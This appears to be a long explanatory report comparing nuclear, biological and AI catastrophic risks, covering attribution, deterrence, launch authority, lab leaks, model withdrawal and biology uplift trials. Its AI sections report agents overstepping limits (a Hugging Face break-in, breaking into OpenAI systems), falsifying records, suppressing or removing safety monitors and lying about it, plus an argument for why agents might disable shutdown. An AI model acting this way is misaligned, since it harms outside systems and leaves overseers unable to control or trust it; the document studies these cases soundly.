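The first person to die in the 2001 American anthrax attacks was a photo editor in Florida. When doctors diagnosed him in early October, the US health secretary called it an isolated case and mentioned that he had drunk from a stream. The first letters had been mailed more than two weeks earlier. Investigators knew the attack was deliberate once they found letters containing spores, but finding the sender took years.

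The FBI spent 600,000 hours investigating the 2001 anthrax letters and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which originally came from a dead cow in Texas. That didn't narrow down the possible sources much, because laboratories around the world had samples of the strain.

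Small differences within the powder were more useful. Scientists grew the bacteria, saw that some colonies looked unusual, and used genetic analysis to trace this to rare mutations. The FBI collected about a thousand samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations. Only eight had all four, and the FBI traced them all to a flask called RMR-1029 at a US Army laboratory. Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist who looked after the flask, killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone.

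The National Research Council's committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask RMR-1029 being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The flask was also not the immediate source, so if the material originally came from it, someone would have had to grow a new batch.

*Anthrax* (2014), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the laboratories had generally validated their tests, but that the FBI had no measure of how uncertain the results were. One test missed its target mutation 43% of the time, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. If that rate held for all the samples and the other tests were perfect, about 14 samples had all four mutations and the FBI missed six of them. Those six might also have come from the flask, or they might have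 pointed to someone else.

The FBI replied that the science was never its only evidence, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. It also relied on Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory and his behaviour during the investigation. He may well have been guilty, but the case never went to trial.

### COVID-19 and engineered DNA

Investigators still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began naturally or by accident. Many of the first known patients, in Wuhan in December 2019, had links to a market that sold live wild animals. Swabs from the market were later found to contain the virus alongside DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it, but the animals were gone before anyone tested them. Wuhan also has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses, though nobody has shown that it held this virus or an ancestor close enough to have given rise to it.

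In June 2025, a World Health Organization panel of 27 experts finished more than three years' work on the origin of COVID-19. WHO (2025) announced that all hypotheses remained open, including a laboratory leak, and that the panel had not received much of the information it needed. China had not provided hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, or details about the animals at the markets and safety at Wuhan's laboratories. Twenty-three of the panel's members wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that no one can be certain without more data.

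A map like the one of Sverdlovsk is much less useful for finding the source of a contagious disease. Every victim at Sverdlovsk had probably been in the path of the spores, but most people with COVID-19 caught it from somebody else, so only the first few cases are much help in finding the source. Doctors probably never saw those cases, since genetic estimates put the first human infections weeks before the first known patient.

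The evidence has not settled the political dispute over Covid-19's origin either. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed that the government's former best-known infectious-disease expert, Anthony Fauci, had influenced intelligence assessments of the question, according to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026). Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that the release of Fauci's diaries revived the argument in July.

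An engineered pathogen might be easier to trace, because laboratories tend to reuse the same pieces of DNA and join them in the same ways. A 2020 competition tested how well software could recognise these habits (Crook et al., 2022). Teams trained programs on tens of thousands of plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) from more than a thousand laboratories. For plasmids not in its training data, the best program ranked the correct laboratory first about 80% of the time and in its top ten about 95% of the time.

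A list of ten laboratories would be a very good start for a police investigation, but a first guess that is wrong one time in five is weak grounds for retaliating against a country. The plasmids also came from scientists who had deposited them for others to use and had no reason to disguise their work. A program like this can't identify a laboratory missing from its training data, or the source of a pathogen taken straight from nature, because nobody designed it.

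### AI incidents

Investigators of an AI incident have to establish which model was involved, who was operating it, and whether the harm came from an instruction, an error or the system's own conduct. They may learn one of these without learning the others.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it had detected in mid-September. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made four to six important decisions in each attack.

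Anthropic could identify the model easily because it was running on the company's own service. The cause was also fairly clear. People had chosen the targets and tricked the model by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. The operators were harder to identify. Anthropic said with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it didn't publish the evidence. Outside security researchers complained that the report left out technical details they needed to check this claim, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Anthropic could well be right, but a government considering retaliation would need more evidence than the company's statement.

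In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to a November report by the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The patients at Sverdlovsk were in hospital within days, but people may not notice that their records have been stolen or altered, so they may depend on the AI company to tell them.

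Investigators who know that the agent was OpenAI's still may not know why it broke in. Somebody might have told it to, or given it a badly worded task or too much access, or the agent might have found that breaking in was a useful step towards its goal. The victim's records could look the same in every case, so investigators would need the agent's instructions and a full log of its actions. The agent's own explanation would help, but models' explanations of their actions aren't always accurate.

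Investigators can also run the same model again from the same starting point, changing one instruction at a time to see whether it still breaks in. Nobody can do this with a real outbreak. Such tests are harder when many agents influence one another, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The developer also owns the evidence and may have good reasons to keep it private.

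If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no logs. Investigators might recognise the model from its output, but that hardly narrows the search if a million people have downloaded it. They would have to trace stolen money and rented servers and look for the attacker's mistakes, as they do with ordinary hackers.

### When attribution deters an attack

Governments want to identify attackers partly to discourage the next one. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from an attack and to suffer a punishment L, measured in the same units, if the victim traces it. If p is the chance of this happening, the attacker expects to end up with G − pL. The threat of punishment therefore deters the attack when

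p × L > G

If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if punished, the chance of being traced, p, has to be above 10% to deter the attack. If the punishment is only 20, p has to be above 50%. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of these numbers, which is why Lieber and Press want American officials to stop belittling their ability to trace a bomb.

For a nuclear handover, p is the chance that the victim identifies the terrorists, traces their sponsor and is confident enough to retaliate. If the chances of these steps were 97%, 80% and 70% (partly invented numbers), p would be about 54%. That is far more than enough to deter a sponsor that expects to be destroyed. The usual punishments for cyberattacks, sanctions and criminal charges against people abroad, are mild, so p would have to be much higher to deter them.

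Being able to trace an attack does little to deter someone who expects to die in it or welcomes punishment. A cult that wants to bring about the end of the world has no reason to fear retaliation. Governments can still deter people who might supply such a group, if they want to live.

Accidents don't fit the condition either, because nobody causes them on purpose to gain something. The threat of punishment can make laboratories and companies more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide what went wrong, as the Soviet Union did after Sverdlovsk.

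False accusations weaken deterrence even when they don't start a war. If an innocent state has a chance q of suffering the same punishment anyway, it gains less by staying innocent, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × L > G

If a state would gain 10 from an attack and lose 20 if punished, a 60% chance of punishment is enough to deter it, because the expected loss is 12. But if the state has a 20% chance of the same punishment even when innocent, it already expects to lose 4. Attacking then adds only 8 to its expected loss, which is less than the gain of 10, so the state is better off attacking.

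It is easy to blame the wrong source under pressure. In October 2001 ABC News reported that the powder in that year's anthrax letters contained bentonite, an additive it linked to Iraq. Later tests found no evidence that anyone had added such a substance. The FBI also spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who turned out to be innocent. In 2008 the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Attackers can also plant false clues. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics put code in their malware that pointed to North Korea.

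An AI agent that causes harm on its own may have no sponsor to punish. Threatening to shut it down would deter it only if it understood the threat and its goals gave it a reason to avoid shutdown, which would also be a reason to hide. Governments could punish the developer instead. That might make developers more careful, as with other accidents, but only if investigators could show whose model it was and what the developer had done wrong. If the agent was running on stolen weights or an open-weight model that strangers had modified, investigators might find nobody whose punishment would discourage the next case.

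## Control over starting, limiting and stopping the harm

Deterrence works only on people who control the harm, and someone who can start, limit or stop it often can't do all three. A president can choose the time and target of a nuclear strike but can't recall the missiles once launched. An epidemic may start without anyone choosing it, yet health workers can sometimes end it.

### Who can launch a nuclear weapon

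In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule, called sole authority, to a 1948 National Security Council decision. The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024. Presidents prove who they are with codes on a card. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after he was shot in 1981.

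Governments want nuclear weapons to always work when ordered and never work otherwise. In testimony to the US Senate, political scientist Feaver (2017) explained that measures that serve one aim can undermine the other. For example, locks called permissive action links stop a thief without the code from using a weapon, but they also stop a crew from carrying out a real order if it never receives the code.

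Requiring two people to act has a similar drawback. Suppose an officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without an order and a 5% chance of refusing a real one. If a launch requires two such officers and they act independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to 1 in a million, but the chance that at least one refuses a real order rises to almost 10%.

Each nuclear-armed state has struck its own balance, which has shifted over time, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). President Eisenhower let some commanders use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him. An article on the website War on the Rocks describes the extreme case, a "dead hand" system that would ensure a launch even if the country's leaders were dead. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, though officers in a bunker reportedly still had to approve the launch.

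Locks and two-person rules guard against a launch that nobody ordered, but not against a valid order that a president gives for a bad reason. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later made him retire.

A sane leader may still have false information. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Real missiles would have arrived in about half an hour. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new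 satellites, and ground radars had detected no missiles. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war, because he couldn't launch anything himself and his superiors might have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. But he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and the Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to check. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

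### Who decides to release a model

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the president's sole authority with the power of people who run leading AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Each can decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Gibbons accepts that the two powers differ greatly. A president's order could kill multitudes within half an hour, whereas a model causes harm later, when people use it maliciously. But Gibbons finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person.

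The Federation of American Scientists cites polling in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed requiring the president to get someone else's agreement to use nuclear weapons first. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries already involve more than one person in the decision.

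The head of an AI company has less secure authority than a president. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days, so the board's check on him was weak in practice. Releasing an AI model also takes weeks of work by many people who could object, while a missile crew has minutes to act and is trained to obey.

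The company head has even less power to prevent harm by refusing to act. A president's refusal to launch prevents any American nuclear launch, but a rival can release a similar AI model even if the company head refuses to release one. Once a model is released, any user can decide to misuse it, and an AI agent may take a harmful action that neither the company nor the user asked for.

### How pathogens escape from laboratories

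Laboratories keep dangerous microbes behind several barriers, so one failure shouldn't be enough to let them out. Staff open samples inside cabinets that draw air inwards. Fans keep the air pressure lower in the room than in the corridor, so that air leaks in rather than out. Filters clean the exhaust air, and heat or chemicals sterilise the waste. At the highest safety level, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into a sealed cabinet.

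Many accidents happen because someone wrongly believes that a sample is harmless, so the barriers don't protect them. In 2003 a student in Singapore studying West Nile virus caught SARS because the sample also contained the SARS virus. The following year, researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently after colleagues brought virus they thought they had killed into an ordinary laboratory. The infection spread outside the institute to relatives and hospital contacts. Nine people fell ill, and one of them, a researcher's mother, died.

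Equipment failures can also release a pathogen. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, leaked from old drains at a research site at Pirbright in southern England. Vehicles probably carried contaminated soil to the first infected farm.

Most known escapes have caused few infections or none. The likely exception is the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977. Flu viruses normally change a great deal in 27 years, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so somebody had probably kept it in a freezer. People probably started the pandemic unintentionally. It may have come from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong, but nobody has established which.

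### How far an attacker can limit the harm

The warheads on modern nuclear missiles usually land within a few hundred metres of their target, and none can choose another target by itself. Their effects are harder to control. In 1954 an American test bomb at Bikini Atoll was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone.

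Limiting a war is harder than limiting one strike, since the opponent chooses how to reply. Another War on the Rocks article argues that a country's control over even its own weapons weakens after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that conflicts with tight control.

Someone who releases a contagious pathogen can choose at most the first victims. In 1942 Japanese troops spread cholera, plague and other diseases in Zhejiang, in eastern China, and other Japanese units then entered the contaminated area. A Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that more than 10,000 of these soldiers fell ill and about 1,700 died. A government could vaccinate its own people first, but a mass campaign against a disease that nobody has would attract attention, and the pathogen might evolve to escape the vaccine.

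This is a good reason for a state not to use a contagious weapon, but it wouldn't discourage a group that wants everyone to die. Anthrax is easier to confine because people don't pass it on, though its spores can last for decades. Britain tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943, and the government didn't declare the island safe until 1990.

A company that hosts an AI model can limit who uses it and block particular requests. It has much less control over an agent that has got into somebody else's computers. People who run open-weight models on their own machines set their own limits, and they can train the models further to stop them refusing harmful requests.

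### Stopping a missile

"Once launched, a nuclear-armed missile cannot be recalled or aborted," according to NTI's *Nuclear Use Authority*. Test missiles carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them in flight, but armed missiles don't, partly because an enemy might learn to send the self-destruct signal.

The defender can try to shoot the warhead down. The main American defence against long-range missiles has had 44 interceptors, which have hit their targets in slightly more than half their tests. Firing four at each warhead would use them all up on 11 warheads. If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of success, the defence would stop any one warhead about 96% of the time, but all 11 only about 63% of the time. Russia has well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles. President Trump ordered a much larger defence in 2025, but an attacker can respond by adding warheads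 or decoys.

### Stopping an epidemic

Nobody can recall a released pathogen either, but people can break the chain of infections. The simplest way is to isolate the sick. How well this works depends on how much the disease spreads before people feel ill. If a is the share of infections that people pass on before they have symptoms, and c is the share of later infections that isolation prevents, the reproduction number falls to

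R × (1 − c × (1 − a))

An outbreak shrinks when its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1. Suppose this number is 3 without isolation. If 10% of infections happen before cases can be isolated, isolation has to prevent about 74% of the rest for the outbreak to shrink. If 40% happen before then, even perfect isolation leaves a reproduction number of 1.2, and the outbreak keeps growing unless officials also trace and quarantine contacts or people meet less often.

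Differences in when patients were infectious largely explain why SARS ended and COVID-19 didn't. SARS patients were most infectious several days after they fell ill, usually when they were already in hospital, whereas COVID-19 spread widely from people who felt well. Health workers stopped the SARS outbreak by July 2003, about eight months after the first cases, without a vaccine. By then, about 8,100 people had caught SARS and 774 had died.

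Vaccines can stop diseases that isolation can't, but often not in time for the first wave.

| Outbreak | Clock starts | Vaccine available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | Scientists identify the virus, April | First US vaccinations, October | About 6 months |
| COVID-19 | Scientists publish the genome, January 2020 | First doses in Britain after large trials, December 2020 | 11 months |
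| Sudan virus (a relative of Ebola), Uganda, 2022 | Government declares the outbreak, 20 September | Doses for a trial arrive, 8 December | 79 days |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Government declares the outbreak, 30 January | Trial vaccinations begin, 3 February | 4 days |

The COVID-19 vaccine was developed very quickly by past standards. The first volunteer received an injection about two months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. Even so, roughly 3 million people had died by the end of 2020. During Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, experimental vaccine doses arrived after the last known patient had recovered. When Ebola broke out there again in 2025, vaccination began within four days because researchers had kept doses in the country.

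Making enough vaccine is a further problem. If a vaccine prevents a fraction E of infections, the share of people who need it to stop a disease from spreading is

(1 − 1/R) / E

At an R of 3 and an E of 90%, that is 74% of the population, or more than 6 billion people worldwide.

Treatments can arrive sooner if doctors already have the drug. A British trial found in June 2020, about three months after it began, that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The drug did nothing to stop the virus from spreading. But people can sometimes stop a disease permanently. The intensive campaign against smallpox began in 1967, and the last natural case was in 1977.

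### Withdrawing an AI model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut off a user, restore an earlier version or shut the model down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model took unwanted actions, then restored limited access with new training and monitoring.

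Shutting an AI agent down doesn't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a problem.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw them. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove the copies that people had already saved. A developer can change its licence or publish a safer version, but the old file still works. Testing before release therefore matters more than it does for a hosted model, because it is the developer's last chance to find a dangerous ability while it can still withhold the weights.

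Some people see this permanence as an advantage. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented wide access to very powerful AI as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Open-weight models offer some of that protection because nobody can take them away from their users. A day earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models, though not a blanket ban. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it starts to escape human control. Such tools could stop new models, but people would keep the weights they already have.

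### Why planning makes an AI agent harder to stop

An AI agent that plans can anticipate a countermeasure before anyone uses it and share its conclusions with other agents. Warheads and viruses can't reason about the people trying to stop them. Some missiles release decoys, but engineers planned those before the launch. Viruses can become resistant to a drug, but only through mutation and selection, so resistant variants spread after people start using the drug.

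An AI agent could try to prevent its operators from shutting it down even if it had no fear of death or interest in power. Suppose training has rewarded an agent only for finishing its task. It would finish 90% of the time if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will halt it first, so its overall chance of finishing is 72%. Disabling the operators' means of stopping it would raise that to 90%, so an agent that simply maximised its chance of finishing would do so.

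Developers can try to train agents to prioritise stop orders over their tasks. It is hard to make this hold in situations the training didn't cover, including ones where the agent doesn't recognise that it is interfering with a safeguard.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which were supposed to work in isolation. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging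 Face.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

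The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined anyway, because they expected the result to help the group and tended to help their peers. OpenAI describes a few agents that refused, and one that stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised but resumed after another agent told it to go ahead.

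People were slow to regain control. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to start halting the tests. OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights, which works only if no copy has left the company.

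OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Petrov was in the opposite position, because a Soviet leader who reacted to a false alarm might have started a nuclear war, while an AI company that does so loses some hours of computing.

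OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and agreed to seven questions, which didn't include whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR couldn't run the main model itself and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

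### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the systems that watch for misconduct (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). In one case, on 3 October, a researcher told an agent not to post messages in the company's chat system while searching it. The agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but no person received its warnings.

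The second case came to light three days later. A user had asked an agent to copy a design from existing code, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. The first agent passed the job on with a looser version of that instruction, and the monitor was gone when the work was finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent falsely said no.

OpenAI's systems stopped neither run automatically. The company has also seen several cases in which agents started new programs with monitoring switched off.

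### Over-persistence or early loss of control?

OpenAI has not determined whether the October agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence. The same uncertainty applies to the July break-in.

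There is good evidence for over-persistence. The July agents were mostly stuck on impossible tasks and trying to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, writes in a summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. In a June progress report, METR (2026) had found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when tasks were hard. It knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

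But an agent with harmless motives could still be hard to stop. Some of the July agents set their own tasks aside to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, all apparently small tests. In the October case, a misread instruction could explain why the agent removed the monitor, but it explains the denial less well. The denial may still have been a mistake, since models sometimes misreport their own work.

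In the July break-in, the agents escaped control for several days, mostly because nobody was watching. Hugging Face and OpenAI shut them out once staff understood what was happening, so it was not a full loss of control. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last warning before something worse.

OpenAI plans three kinds of test to tell the explanations apart, according to Zorz. One uses pairs of tasks in which a safety monitor obstructs the agent in one version and ordinary software obstructs it in the same way in the other. An over-persistent agent should remove both about equally often, while an agent that tends to evade oversight should remove the monitor more often. If agents removed the ordinary software in 1% of runs and the monitor in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each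 version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

OpenAI also plans to restart agents from just before they acted to see how often they make the same choice, and to examine the model's internal activity for signs of why. Another useful test would be to give agents an accepted way to report that a task is impossible. If they then stopped interfering with safeguards, over-persistence would be the better explanation. Evasion would be more likely if they kept interfering when doing so no longer helped with the task or made it harder.

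A reassuring result would still leave some doubt. The July agents spent days reasoning about how OpenAI would score them, so a model might recognise the test and behave better in it than in real use.

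## AI as a cause of biological or nuclear catastrophe

An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe while still under human control. It might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, or give a president a false warning of incoming missiles. A resulting pandemic or nuclear war would count as both an AI catastrophe and a biological or nuclear one. The three risks are not independent, because progress in AI can make a pandemic or a nuclear war more or less likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact.

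### How much AI helps people with biology

"Uplift" is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what they could do without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving some people AI models and others only the internet. Three such trials tested different kinds of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on biology problems they solved on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested participants on writing plans for attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested participants on laboratory work.

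| Kind of work | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 57 biology novices | Eight sets of problems, some allowing up to 13 hours | Over 17% correct, against about 5% |
| Planning | 527 non-experts | Plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | No material uplift for biological or nuclear plans, but uplift for radiological ones |
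| Laboratory work | 153 novices | Eight weeks of practical tasks that model the rebuilding of a virus | 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% |

In the first result, accuracy rose about three and a half times. The gain is often misquoted as 4.16-fold, including in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. AI made no difference on a virology design task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so some of its benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right source.

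Test scores are also becoming less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks.

In the planning trial, Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model. Some participants wrote a plan with the model, some wrote one without it, and some used it to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. A model that helped only with new plans would fail this test, so "no material uplift" does not mean no help. The experts thought the biological plans were unlikely to work, and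 their lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%. The nuclear participants planned to smuggle material, not to build a bomb. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are educated guesses.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller planning trial, which compared a new model, Beam, with another AI model, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither gives novices material help. A small sample with one extreme result is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a comparison of two AI models can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

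People with some training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, plans written by biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, though graders considered none of them fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of experts.

### Why AI made so little difference in the laboratory

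The participants in the laboratory trial had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, and the AI models had no safety filters. Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI still got further at almost every stage. In a combined analysis added after the main results, Hong and colleagues estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

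Many of the novices' failures may have begun with wrong advice from the models rather than with a lack of practical skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, the original count implied that 56 people with AI had started the practical work with the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

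Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the same trial. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Respondents also gave a median chance of 0.3% that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, they lowered this to 0.2%. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised it to 0.7%. These numbers are opinions, but they show how closely the respondents connect the two hazards, since imagining a change in what AI can do more than doubled their original estimate of a biological risk.

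### Skill, materials and the weakest step

Sceptics argue that biological weapons need practical skill and materials, which chatbots do not provide. Evidence from outside the uplift trials gives this some support. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

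*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basics. The laboratory trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive and growing, far more than the researchers had expected. But after eight weeks with unlimited attempts, more than nine in ten people in each group had not completed the core tasks.

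Part of the disagreement is about how the steps combine. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the novice would succeed about 3% of the time. If AI multiplied the chance at each step by 1.4, to 70%, the overall chance would rise to about 17%. A modest benefit at each step can therefore produce a large overall benefit. But if one step has a 1% chance of success and AI can't improve it, the overall chance stays below 1%, however much AI helps with the other four. The laboratory trial doesn't show which case is closer to reality, because the researchers supplied the materials and equipment and the participants didn't have to avoid the police.

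AI could also reduce the need for laboratory skills by controlling robots. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an OpenAI document describing a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model could carry out alone. If a model could do this with real equipment, a novice would need access to an automated laboratory instead of years of practice, though the laboratory's owner could refuse the work.

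### Developers' safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and several also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check conversations for signs of weapons work. Anthropic introduced stricter protections of this kind in May 2025, partly because its own trials had found uplift. After finding radiological uplift, Amazon gave its model more safety training and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

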